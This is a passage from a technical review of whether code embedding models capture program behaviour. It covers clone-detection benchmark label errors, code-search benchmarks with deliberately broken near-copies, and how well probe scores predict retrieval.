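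Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. However, the altered model often produced only comments or nothing at all, and adding the direction mainly promoted spaces, tabs and comment markers. The direction may therefore be needed for writing code of any kind. If it were specific to correctness, the altered model should still write programs that run, but more of them would give wrong answers.

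## What probing says about clone detection

Many neural clone detectors report F1 scores above 90% on Java code that supposedly does the same thing in different ways. If those scores are right, the models represent behaviour much better than most probes suggest. But many of them come from a single benchmark, BigCloneBench, whose labels have a serious problem.

### Four types of clone

Researchers usually sort clones into four types. Here is an invented function with one clone of each type:

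```python
# Original
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s

# Type 1: only layout and comments differ
def total(xs):
    s = 0    # running total

    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s

# Type 2: names or literal values also differ
def add_up(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result

# Type 3: some statements also differ
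def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            s += x
    return s

# Type 4: different code that does the same thing
def total(xs):
    return sum(xs)
```

Types 1 to 3 depend only on the text, so these clones can behave differently. The Type 3 clone above ignores negative numbers. A Type 2 clone could start from `s = 1` and return a total one too high. Only Type 4 is defined by behaviour, and no procedure can identify every such pair. The border between Types 3 and 4 is vague because the usual definition of Type 3 sets no limit on how many statements may differ.

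Researchers often accept a looser match than functional equivalence. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*, Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) give an example from Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Two functions deduct an amount from a user's balance and send it to someone else, but only one checks that the payment went through. If the payment fails, the other function still deducts the money. The researchers call the pair semantically equivalent because both functions have the same goal.

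There are two main ways to detect clones with embeddings. The simpler one sets a threshold $\delta$ and reports programs $a$ and $b$ as clones if

$$\mathrm{sim}(v_a, v_b) \ge \delta$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their embeddings and sim is usually the cosine. The other trains a classifier on labelled pairs, often while fine-tuning the model that produces the vectors. A linear probe on the two vectors side by side wouldn't be enough, because it adds a score for one program to a score for the other and so can't check whether they match. Some classifiers read both programs together, which is expensive. Comparing 10,000 functions this way takes about 50 million runs of the model, while a threshold on embeddings needs only 10,000 runs and some cheap arithmetic.

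Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, report that CodeBERT's original embeddings reached an F1 of 0.241 on BigCloneBench at the best threshold, the same score a detector would get by calling every pair a clone. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.452, and CodeBERT fine-tuned on the benchmark reached 0.941. Almost all of CodeBERT's success therefore comes from learning the benchmark's labels, so interpreting its score depends on what those labels mean.

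### How BigCloneBench labels its pairs

BigCloneBench contains Java methods from about 25,000 open-source projects. Its creators chose 43 common tasks, such as "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", and wrote a short specification and at least one example method for each. They then searched the projects for methods containing keywords likely to appear in such code. Human judges decided whether each method performed the task, and 88% of the methods had only one judge. A method could qualify even if it also performed "additional related or unrelated tasks".

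The judges never compared two methods. Instead, the creators automatically labelled every pair of methods with the same task as clones. For "Copy File", 3,084 accepted methods and six examples produce

$$\frac{3090 \times 3089}{2} = 4{,}772{,}505$$

pairs. Suppose one method copies a settings file before starting a game, and another copies a database and emails a report. Both copy a file, so the benchmark would label them as clones.

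The creators also sorted the clone pairs automatically by how much text the methods share. Pairs that share less than half of their lines or tokens go into a category called "Weakly Type-3/Type-4", which makes up 95.3% of the 8.9 million clone pairs. Researchers commonly use this category to test semantic clone detection.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked 406 pairs from this category by hand. Each independently judged whether the two methods had the same main purpose, and they then discussed the 42 pairs they disagreed on. They accepted only 27 pairs as clones. After weighting the tasks by their share of the benchmark, they estimate that 93.9% of such pairs are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). If all 42 disputed pairs counted as clones, the estimate would still be 84.4%.

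These figures depend on requiring the same main purpose. Someone who wants to find any code that copies a file might reasonably accept the game and the database as a match. But Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no paper that used the labels in this looser sense, and the labels are often wrong even by that standard. Both judged that 219 of the 779 methods in their sample (28%) didn't perform the labelled task at all. One method labelled "Transpose a Matrix" calculates distances between points, and another generates a random graph. However, 200 of the 219 were labelled "Copy File", and some of these may be borderline cases because Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul didn't count writing to a stream other than a file as copying a file.

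Their own standard is still looser than functional equivalence. They accepted pairs of methods whose main purpose was secure hashing, even when the algorithm or encoding differed. Two different hash algorithms give different outputs for practically every input. GPT-4o, which they later used as a check, rejected seven of these pairs. Correcting the labels by their standard would therefore give a useful test of whether a model recognises a program's task, but little evidence of whether it represents exact behaviour.

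### What a high score can mean

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul judged that 128 of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset made claims that the mislabelling could weaken. An initial screening by GPT-4o flagged 174 of the 179, which did little to separate the affected papers from the rest. The count of 128 comes from two human reviewers, one of whom worked without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions. Many of the 128 papers also report results on other datasets, so the count doesn't mean that all of them are wrong. It may also miss papers that used derived versions of the benchmark without citing the original.

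ASTNN, a 2019 neural network that reads syntax trees, had a reported recall of 88.3% on the disputed category, meaning that it found 88.3% of the labelled clones. If only 6 of every 100 labelled clones have the same main purpose, ASTNN must have accepted at least 82 of the other 94. A detector that recognised only methods with the same purpose would have found about 6 of the 100. The estimate of mislabelling comes from a later version of the benchmark, so the exact numbers may not apply to ASTNN's test. But if the rate was anywhere near as high, ASTNN had learned to predict something other than a shared purpose.

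There are several simpler things it could have learned:

- **The majority label.** The downloadable version has about 8.6 million clone pairs and only 279,032 non-clone pairs. Calling every pair a clone gives an F1 of 98.4%.
- **A single task.** "Copy File" accounts for about 55% of the disputed pairs, so a detector that recognised only file copying could find more than half of the labelled clones.
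- **Shared names.** In a 2022 study, Yu and colleagues trained a linear model on identifier names alone, and it did about as well as leading neural detectors. When they replaced the names in the test code, the F1 scores of three such detectors fell by 16% to 27%.
- **A fixed list of topics.** Some derived datasets add non-clone pairs by assuming that methods with different task labels can't be clones. One of them has the same ten tasks in its training and test sets, so a classifier could learn to recognise ten topics and answer "clone" whenever they match.

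The first two results are calculations about the dataset and don't show that any particular model used these shortcuts. The experiment with names is stronger evidence, because it changed the input and the trained detectors got worse. But the drop in performance is hard to interpret, since most of the labels the detectors failed to reproduce were probably wrong.

The added non-clone pairs also contradict the benchmark's rule for clones. At least 77 methods labelled "Copy Directory" call another method to copy a file. By the original rule, they should count as clones of the "Copy File" methods because they share a task, but the assumption behind the derived datasets would make these pairs non-clones.

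Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul do not dispute BigCloneBench's value for its original purpose, testing whether tools find textual clones (Types 1 to 3). They suggest that some text-based tools may be better than their scores imply, because rejecting a mislabelled pair counts as an error. BigCloneBench's creators wrote in 2022 that they hadn't intended it for semantic clone detection, and they gave feedback on a draft of the critique. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also asked the researchers behind seven papers they discuss for comments, but received none.

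Switching to another benchmark solves only part of the problem. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven current embedding models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a balanced sample of BigCloneBench and on six other datasets, mostly made up of contest solutions. With cosine similarity alone, the models had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81 on BigCloneBench and 0.94 to 1.00 on the others. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul say the gap may be a sign of bad labels, but acknowledge that BigCloneBench may just be harder.

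BigCloneBench is probably harder than the contest datasets, whatever the quality of its labels. Its original non-clones come from the same keyword search as its clones, so the two share much of their vocabulary. In the contest datasets, a non-clone pair is two solutions to different problems, which usually differ in topic, names and input format. An AUC of 1.00 on such pairs shows that a model can tell problems apart, but not that it can distinguish a correct solution from a slightly wrong one, which Gemini Embedding 2 often failed to do in *ExecRetrieval*.

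### What a model loses when it learns to detect clones

If fine-tuning teaches a model to use shortcuts, its hidden states might also lose information about the code. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned separate copies of PLBART for five tasks and then repeated their probes. Three tasks involved generating code or text: translating Python into Java, writing Java from a description, and summarising Java in English. The other two were classification tasks, clone detection and defect prediction.

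The copies trained to detect clones and predict defects lost the most information. The translation model lost almost none, and the other two writing models usually lost slightly more. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that models trained for classification may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or semantics.

There is a less worrying explanation for the clone detection results. The probes tested properties such as the depth of the syntax tree, a token's position in it, and the likely name of a variable. Two clones can differ in all of these, so a good detector should learn to ignore them. The loop version of `total` has a deeper syntax tree than `return sum(xs)`, and a vector that preserved this difference would make the two look less alike. But a translator must reproduce every variable in the right place, so it needs to track names, scope and data flow.

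A perfect clone detector might therefore lose as much information as one that relied entirely on shortcuts. The probe for right and wrong contest solutions could best distinguish the two, since that label depends on behaviour. But PLBART's vectors were barely better than word counts on that task before fine-tuning, so there was little information to lose.

The results for models trained from scratch are consistent with this explanation. When Troshin and Chirkova trained PLBART's architecture on the same tasks without pre-training, the probes usually did much worse and sometimes came close to the simple baselines. A model can evidently learn to detect clones without making all of these properties easy to decode. The clone data came from CodeXGLUE, which includes both BigCloneBench and POJ-104, a set of solutions to programming exercises. If the model was trained on BigCloneBench, that dataset's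 labels would also have made shortcuts easy to learn.

The suspicion that models rely on spurious features is more convincing for defect prediction. Many defects involve a variable that has the wrong value or no value, so a model that loses track of data flow should be worse at predicting them. Weissberg and colleagues found that a classifier using 23 syntactic metrics nearly matched fine-tuned models at detecting vulnerabilities, which also supports the suspicion.

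### Does representing behaviour better help?

A more direct test is to improve how a model represents behaviour and see whether it detects clones better. In *TRACED*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a model on execution data. Li and colleagues trained embedding models on pairs of programs that look alike but do different things. Yin and colleagues took vectors from the middle "concept layers" of large language models. The table gives their main results as percentages.

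| Change | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on execution traces | POJ-104, MAP@R | 89.5 (UniXcoder) | 91.2 |
| Training on look-alikes | POJ-104, MAP@R | 94.3 (trained on POJ-104 only) | 95.6 |
| Training on look-alikes | Look-alikes made from POJ-104, share correct | 2.9 (original model) | 56.0 |
| Training on look-alikes | Look-alikes made from HumanEval, share correct | 39.2 (original model) | 97.5 |
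| Middle-layer vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | CodeNet pairs, F1 | 68.4 (prompting) | 82.3 |
| Middle-layer vectors, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeNet pairs, F1 | 76.8 (prompting) | about 86 |

None of these tests uses BigCloneBench's labels. POJ-104 has 500 solutions to each of 104 problems, and two programs count as clones if they solve the same problem. For each program, a model ranks the others by similarity. The score for one query is

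$$\mathrm{AP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,r(i)$$

where $R$ is 499, the number of other solutions to the same problem. $P(i)$ is the share of correct results among the first $i$, and $r(i)$ is 1 if result $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. MAP@R is the average over all queries.

TRACED continues UniXcoder's training on 121,319 execution traces of C programs from CodeNet. The model receives a program and an input, and learns to predict hidden tokens, approximate variable values and which lines run. It doesn't need inputs or traces to detect clones later. It was then fine-tuned on 64 of the POJ-104 problems and tested on 24 others, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising the test problems.

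The gain of 1.7 points may not come entirely from the traces, because TRACED was also trained on more C code than UniXcoder. Ding and colleagues separated the two effects in a test of predicting a program's full execution path, but not in clone detection. In that test, UniXcoder was correct in 63.7% of cases, a version trained further on the code text alone in 65.6%, and TRACED in 71.6%, so the extra code accounted for about a quarter of the improvement. TRACED's lead in clone detection is also smaller when measured against the score of 90.6 that Li and colleagues list for UniXcoder. Ding and colleagues note that they had to start from a weaker version of UniXcoder because the best ones weren't public.

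The traces are also too coarse to capture some differences in behaviour. TRACED puts all whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 in one category. If `range_sum` and its buggy copy `short_sum` were written in C, their results would fall in the same category for every n from 2 to 140. Training on such labels might help a model recognise similar computations, but it does little to help it distinguish a correct program from one with an off-by-one error.

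Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write variants of existing programs. Some variants behaved like the original and some didn't, and both groups included code that looked similar to the original and code that looked different. Li and colleagues ran tests to check the labels, so their labels for similar-looking code are much more reliable than BigCloneBench's.

The original embedding model accepted all the equivalent pairs made from POJ-104, but also nearly all the look-alikes. After training, it still accepted all the equivalent pairs but rejected 56% of the look-alikes. (Li and colleagues call these scores F1, but they appear to be the share of pairs labelled correctly.) The threshold alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the trained model was more accurate at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, though a better threshold might have helped the original model too.

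It's less certain how well this ability carries over to new programs. Li and colleagues split their data three to one but do not describe keeping variants of the same program on the same side of the split. The trained model may therefore have learned what those programs do, or the kinds of change GPT tends to make. The same concern applies to the 1.3-point gain on POJ-104. The researchers took a source program from each of the 104 problems, so the extra training data may have included variants of solutions to the test problems.

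Adding the look-alike data raised the share of successful code-to-code searches on another dataset, xCodeEval, from 42.3% to 43.4%. This gain is smaller than the one on look-alikes, which would make sense if ordinary benchmarks contain few of them. A model could then get much better at rejecting similar-looking code that does something else with little change in its benchmark score.

Yin and colleagues detected clones among CodeNet solutions in different languages by averaging the hidden states from each layer and applying a similarity threshold chosen on separate validation pairs. Accuracy peaked at layer 9 in Llama and layer 38 in Qwen. Both are among the concept layers the researchers had identified with their similarity and syntax tests. If the best layer were random, this would happen in both models about one time in twenty. This is some evidence that probing can help choose a layer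 for clone detection, although many properties peak near the middle of a model.

The improvement over prompting is less impressive. Yin and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so asking them whether two programs do the same thing is a weak baseline. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven embedding models on CodeNet pairs from the same source, and all seven had F1 scores of 0.98 or higher. They chose the thresholds on the test pairs, which would have raised the scores a little, but probably not enough to explain the difference. For this task, a model trained to produce embeddings therefore works much better than the best layer of a general language model.

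## What probing says about code search

A search tool usually compares a program with a sentence rather than with another program, and the sentence rarely specifies what the program should do in every case. The standard search benchmarks are even less demanding, because a model can get a perfect score by matching topics and words. Newer benchmarks add broken versions of the correct function to the collection, and even the best embedding models usually rank a broken version first.

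### How embedding search works and how benchmarks score it

*CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design of a code search tool. One encoder turns every function in the collection into a vector, which the tool stores in an index. A second encoder turns the query into a vector, and the tool returns the functions whose vectors are nearest to it. The search is fast enough for millions of functions, but the tool has to compute each function's vector before it has the query.

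They trained their encoders on functions paired with the first paragraph of their documentation. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $c_i$ as the vector of function $i$ and $d_i$ as the vector of its documentation, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(c_i \cdot d_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j \cdot d_i)}$$

The model has to match each documentation paragraph to its own function in the batch. The other functions nearly always do something unrelated, especially since Husain and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the data, so recognising the topic is enough to nearly minimise the loss. This training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a function from a broken copy. That would explain why, in Naik and colleagues' study, fine-tuning CodeBERT on code search helped as much with incorrect solutions as with correct ones.

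The main test had the same weakness. The model ranked the right function against 999 others, and the score was the mean reciprocal rank. If the right function is `range_sum` and the others are on different subjects, a model can score 1 by finding the only function about adding up numbers. It would still score 1 if the buggy `short_sum` replaced `range_sum`, because the test doesn't run the code.

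For a second test, programmers graded search results for 99 real queries on a scale from 0 to 3. The score was NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top. With a single relevant function at position $r$, it equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. Under their instructions, graders didn't "have to be absolutely certain about the correctness of the code", and could give the top grade to code that needed minor changes. A common search error was returning a function that did the reverse of the query, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

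For *CoSQA*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) collected 20,604 human judgements on whether a Python function answers a query from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Under their guidelines, a function that returns the distance between two points and one that returns the square of that distance both count as answers to a query about measuring the distance. Someone searching might be happy with either, but the functions are not equivalent, since for the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) the first returns 5 and the second returns 25.

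*CoIR* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined ten datasets covering eight kinds of search. It ranked results by cosine similarity and scored the first ten by NDCG. The best of the ten models tested averaged only 56.3 out of 100, so the benchmark was hard at the time. But *ExecRetrieval* points out that none of these benchmarks systematically pairs each correct function with slightly broken copies. A model that matched topics perfectly would therefore score the same as one that also recognised correct behaviour.

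### How much depends on names

Programmers often write a function and its documentation together, using the same words for both. In the test with 99 queries, Husain and colleagues' best model was a neural bag of words, which ignores word order and so gives `a - b` and `b - a` the same vector. An ordinary keyword search engine was competitive. Zhang and Xin (2021) found that two keyword methods beat several pre-BERT neural models on the same data.

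CodeBERT also relied heavily on names. In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced function and variable names in Python code with placeholders. CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.869 to 0.507, and RoBERTa's, after training on English, fell from 0.809 to 0.419. If each search had the usual 1,000 candidates, a random order would score about 0.0075, so the models still had plenty of other clues. Some of these were probably words too. In one example, the placeholder `func` replaces the name `matchall`, but the call to `re.findall` remains, and the query asks for substrings that match patterns. *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem* (2024) likewise reports lower scores when the query and the code share no distinctive words.

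In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the renaming test on newer models, using 1,245 C and C++ functions. Language models wrote the queries and were instructed to avoid names from the code. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, for OpenAI's large text-embedding model and Voyage-code-3, both released in 2024.

| Functions | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Random names |
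|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library only | OpenAI | 80.2 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Standard library only | Voyage | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| With custom types | OpenAI | 81.7 | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| With custom types | Voyage | 92.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| With helper functions included | OpenAI | 78.8 | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| With helper functions included | Voyage | 85.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that current models rely on superficial features of the text instead of understanding the code. That seems too strong for Voyage-code-3. On functions that use only the standard library, replacing names with random ones lowers its score by just six points. The larger drops for custom types may be partly because renaming removes information. If a type called `Matrix` becomes `class_d` and its definition is elsewhere, no reader could tell from the snippet that the function works on matrices.

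Fine-tuning on renamed code didn't close the gap. It improved the overall results of CodeT5+, a weaker model, but usually made results worse for OASIS, a code-search model that already did well.

Robustness to renaming doesn't show that a vector encodes behaviour, either. Renaming leaves library calls, constants and the code's structure unchanged, and `range_sum` and `short_sum` would still look nearly identical.

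### ExecRetrieval: one correct function among broken copies

*ExecRetrieval*, from September 2026, tests that kind of pair directly. It has 939 Python tasks, each with a description used as the query. Each task has a correct function, a set of tests, and up to four broken versions of the function, each with one small deliberate mistake. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of this code. Running the tests confirmed that every correct function passes all its tests and every broken version fails at least one. The models search all 4,694 functions at once.

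The task `lowest_set_bit` is to find the value of the lowest 1 in a number's binary form. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, the answer is 4. A standard solution is `n & -n`. If we invent a bug by changing `&` to `|`, the function returns −4 instead. Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the task's five functions in the top five places, but it put three broken ones above the correct one.

The study covers 23 configurations of embedding models and BM25, a standard keyword method. The table gives the percentage of queries for which a correct function ranked first, or in the top three, five or ten. The last two rows are calculations for comparison, not results from the paper.

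| Ranking | First | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 33.1 | 82.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 32.9 | 88.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.4 | 78.4 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 11.3 | 70.1 | 93.9 | 98.5 |
| BGE-large | 7.8 | 63.0 | 85.9 | 94.1 |
| BM25 | 5.8 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| The five versions in random order | 20 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
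| A coin toss for each broken version | 6.3 | 68.8 | 100 | 100 |

The best models reliably find code on the right topic. When Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a wrong function first, that function was a broken version of the right one in 624 of 628 cases.

Most of the models pick the correct version of a function less often than a random ordering would, but the weaker ones seem to be nearly insensitive to the mistakes in the other versions, not biased towards them. OpenAI's model put the correct version first in 11.3% of queries, compared with 20% for a random ordering of the five versions. But a random ordering treats the five as interchangeable, and four of them are edits of the fifth. Suppose each edit moves the function's vector slightly, and is equally likely to move it towards the query or away from it. The correct function then comes first only if all four edits move away, which has a probability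 of $1/2^4$, or 6.3%. It comes in the top three 68.8% of the time. The weaker models' results are close to this pattern.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B does slightly or much better than chance, depending on how chance is defined. It ranked at least one broken version above the correct function in 78.4% of queries. Shuffling the candidates at random would do so in 80%, and tossing a separate coin for each broken version would do so in 94%. The figure for Gemini Embedding 2 was 66.8%. The paper also reports results with fewer broken versions in the collection. With only one, both chance rates are 50%.

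| Correct function first (%) | No broken versions | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 33.1 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4 | 71.8 | 54.1 | 41.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6 | 61.3 | 40.9 | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| Random order | 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 20 |
| Coin tosses | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

All three models beat 50% with one broken version, so their rankings favour correct code somewhat. This might be because correct code tends to look more usual than code with a mistake, which would be consistent with the corruption tests on older models.

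### Kinds of mistake

On average across the 23 configurations, a broken version scored at least as high as the correct one in 44.3% of comparisons. The rate was highest for wrong comparison operators (48.0%) and lowest for deleted checks on special cases (39.3%). The other four kinds of bug, including swapped arguments and off-by-one errors, fell between 42.8% and 47.0%. The paper concludes that the failure isn't specific to any kind of bug. But 13 of the 23 configurations ranked the correct function first in under 10% of queries, and averaging in so many near-random results could hide a kind of bug that the best models detect.

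Larger edits were not reliably easier to detect. The rate was 43.4% for single-character changes and 47.5% for changes of 6 to 20 characters. Combining four mistakes in one function lowered the rate only from 49.0% to 47.6%. This test used four open models that all performed close to chance on a single mistake, so it is weak evidence about Gemini.

The bugs were hard to produce. In earlier rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 versions that were meant to be broken, but 127 passed every test. In 40 of those cases, the model wrote in its description of the bug that the code was correct. If the code had not been run, nearly a third of the "wrong" labels in those rounds would have been doubtful. The final instructions therefore allowed only small edits and banned alternative algorithms, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model recognises two different correct solutions.

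Some labels may still be wrong for the query as written. One task asks for the smallest power of two that is at least as large as "a given positive integer n". The correct function starts with a check for n below 2, and one version labelled incorrect leaves this check out. That version still gives the right answer for n = 1, because the remaining steps subtract 1, find no bits to fill in, and add 1 again. It fails only when n is 0 or less, which the query excludes, but the tests include n = 0. A model that ranked this version first would lose the point despite finding a correct answer to the query. The paper acknowledges that its tests may go beyond the inputs a query allows, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

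### When near-copies matter

These results apply only when the collection contains near-copies. The paper suggests these could come from sources such as an agent's saved failed attempts, copied code that someone later fixed in only one place, and old versions in a project's history. It doesn't measure how often near-copies appear in real searches.

Embedding search is also often only the first step, after which another model can reread the candidates or a tool can run them. Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct function in its top five for 99.7% of queries, so a tool with tests could try all five candidates and almost always find it. A tool that used only the first result would get broken code two times out of three on this benchmark.

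### Bugs that people wrote

The mistakes in ExecRetrieval are artificial, whereas *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses existing mistakes from two sources. CodeNet-B has 348 contest problems with accepted and failed submissions in ten languages. Defects4J has 467 pairs of buggy and fixed Java code from open-source projects. The score is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct program above the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

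| Model | CodeNet-B | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.1 | 64.9 |
| RepLLaMA-8B | 48.6 | 65.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52.2 | 62.6 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 59.6 | 68.2 |

The higher scores on Defects4J are probably due to the queries. GPT-4o-mini wrote them by summarising the fixed code, so a query can contain words that the fix introduced. BM25, which only matches words, beat OpenAI's model.

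In CodeNet-B the query is the problem statement, which nobody derived from a solution. Only four of the 23 models Geng and colleagues tested scored above 50%, even though some of the failed submissions don't compile. One reason may be how they chose the programs. They took the fastest accepted submissions, which may use tricks that make them look less like the problem statement. Many models also found few relevant programs of any kind, so their preferences between programs far down the ranking mean little. Voyage-code-3 did find them, with an NDCG of 79.2 out of 100, and its 59.6% is the most informative result. (Some of the other scores look like copying errors, since two pairs of unrelated models have identical results on six of the benchmark's seven datasets.)

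*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar problem. When the top ten results of a text-to-code search included both correct and failed solutions, every model ranked a failed one above all the correct ones more than 55% of the time. Gemini Embedding 2 did so in 64% of these searches, and it retrieved an average of 2.1 failed solutions per query. If each search also had one correct solution in the top ten, a random order would put a failed one ahead about 68% of the time, so Gemini did little better than chance.

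### Why a trained probe might still succeed

It would be a mistake to conclude from these rankings that the vectors contain no information about the bugs. Let $q$ be the query's vector, $v_c$ the correct function's and $v_b$ the broken one's, all of length 1. Cosine similarity ranks the correct function higher when

$$q \cdot (v_c - v_b) > 0$$

Only the part of the difference that points along $q$ affects the result. A linear probe uses $w \cdot (v_c - v_b)$ instead, and training can set $w$ to any vector.

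Suppose the first number in each vector represents the topic and the second represents whether the code is correct. The query is (1, 0), the correct function is (1, 0.1) and the broken one is (1, −0.05). Their cosines with the query are 0.995 and 0.999, so the broken function ranks first. A probe that checks the sign of the second number would classify both correctly. The gaps in ExecRetrieval are about this small, with a median difference of −0.002 between the scores of the correct function and its highest-scoring broken version for both Gemini Embedding 2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

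Some evidence from generative models suggests that such a probe could work. The direction that Ribeiro and Devanbu found in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* helped to pick out correct programs, although differences in style may account for part of its success. Geng and colleagues instead changed the vectors themselves by fine-tuning RepLLaMA on pairs of good and bad code. This improved its preference for good code by as much as 20% to 30%, with little effect on how well it found relevant code. Li and colleagues' training on look-alike programs had a comparable effect. Fine-tuning can add information that the original vectors lacked, so neither result shows what a probe would have found in them.

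A probe for correctness would face a difficulty that a probe for "sorts a list" doesn't. Whether `<` or `<=` is right depends on the task, so there may be no single direction for "correct". A probe could take the query into account by computing

$$s(q, v) = q^{\top} W v$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix. Gemini Embedding 2 produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a full $W$ would have 9.4 million weights. ExecRetrieval has only 3,755 pairs of a correct function and a broken version, so the probe would need a much more restricted matrix to avoid memorising them.

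The paper releases the vectors for all 23 configurations but doesn't train a probe on them. A probe would need a split by task and a text-only baseline, and it should score each function separately. Every broken version is one edit away from the correct function and usually two edits away from the other broken ones, so a method that compared all five vectors could find the correct function by picking the one closest to the others.

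## Do probes predict retrieval? A comparison of fourteen embedding models

A probe's score would help someone choose an embedding model if it predicted how well the model's vectors work in search. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun et al., 2026) provides the data to check this, with probe and search results for 14 embedding models released between 2022 and 2025. Models with better probe scores generally did better at search, but some with nearly identical probe scores differed greatly in search performance.

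### Two axes and five tests

Sun and colleagues place each model on two axes. Functional abstraction is how well its embeddings group programs that do the same job, whatever their language or structure. Implementation fidelity is how well the embeddings preserve the way a program is written, such as its naming, layout and idioms. One probe and one search test measure each axis, and a fifth test measures how far behaviour-preserving edits move the embeddings.

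The functional abstraction experiment uses 3,712 Codeforces problems, each with one solution in C++, one in Java and one in Python. The probe predicts which of 37 algorithm tags apply to a solution's problem. In the search, each solution is a query against the 7,424 solutions in the other two languages. A query succeeds if the top ten results include at least one of the two other solutions to the same problem.

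The implementation fidelity tests use Google Code Jam programs by the 50 most prolific authors in each language. The probe predicts each program's author. The search succeeds if the top ten results include a program that the same author wrote for a different task in the same language.

All the probes have one hidden layer, so they are not linear. For the fifth test, GPT-5.4 rewrote 100 short programs in each language from HumanEval-X, a multilingual set of coding exercises. It made five kinds of edit at three sizes, giving 4,500 edited programs. Each one had to pass 100 tests, and a second language model checked that it contained the requested edit. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of the original and $f(x')$ that of the edited version, then

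$$\mathrm{shift}(x, x') = 100 \times \big(1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'))\big)$$

The probe scores below are F1 averaged over the three languages. The search scores are the share of successful queries, and the last column averages the shift over all kinds and sizes of edit.

| Model | Tag probe | Author probe | Same-problem search | Same-author search | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 0.481 | 7.6 |
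| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.991 | 0.323 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.990 | 0.332 | 3.9 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.985 | 0.471 | 2.9 |
| Jina-code-embeddings-1.5b | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.985 | 0.338 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.942 | 0.413 | 3.5 |
| Doubao-embedding-large | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.865 | 0.601 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.933 | 2.5 |
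| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.500 | 0.948 | 8.2 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.184 | 0.957 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.176 | 0.952 | 6.7 |
| E5-Base | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.147 | 0.935 | 3.5 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.142 | 0.973 | 10.9 |
| UniXcoder | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 0.888 | 16.4 |

The two searches have very different chance levels. Ten random results would include a solution to the same problem about 0.3% of the time, so even UniXcoder's 12.6% is far above chance. If the 50 authors were equally prolific, ten random results would include a program by the same author about 18% of the time, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B's 32.3% is a weak result.

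### How well the probes predicted search

Sun and colleagues report the correlation between the two probes and the correlation between the two searches. The other two correlations below, and all the intervals, are calculated from their published scores. With $n = 14$ models, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

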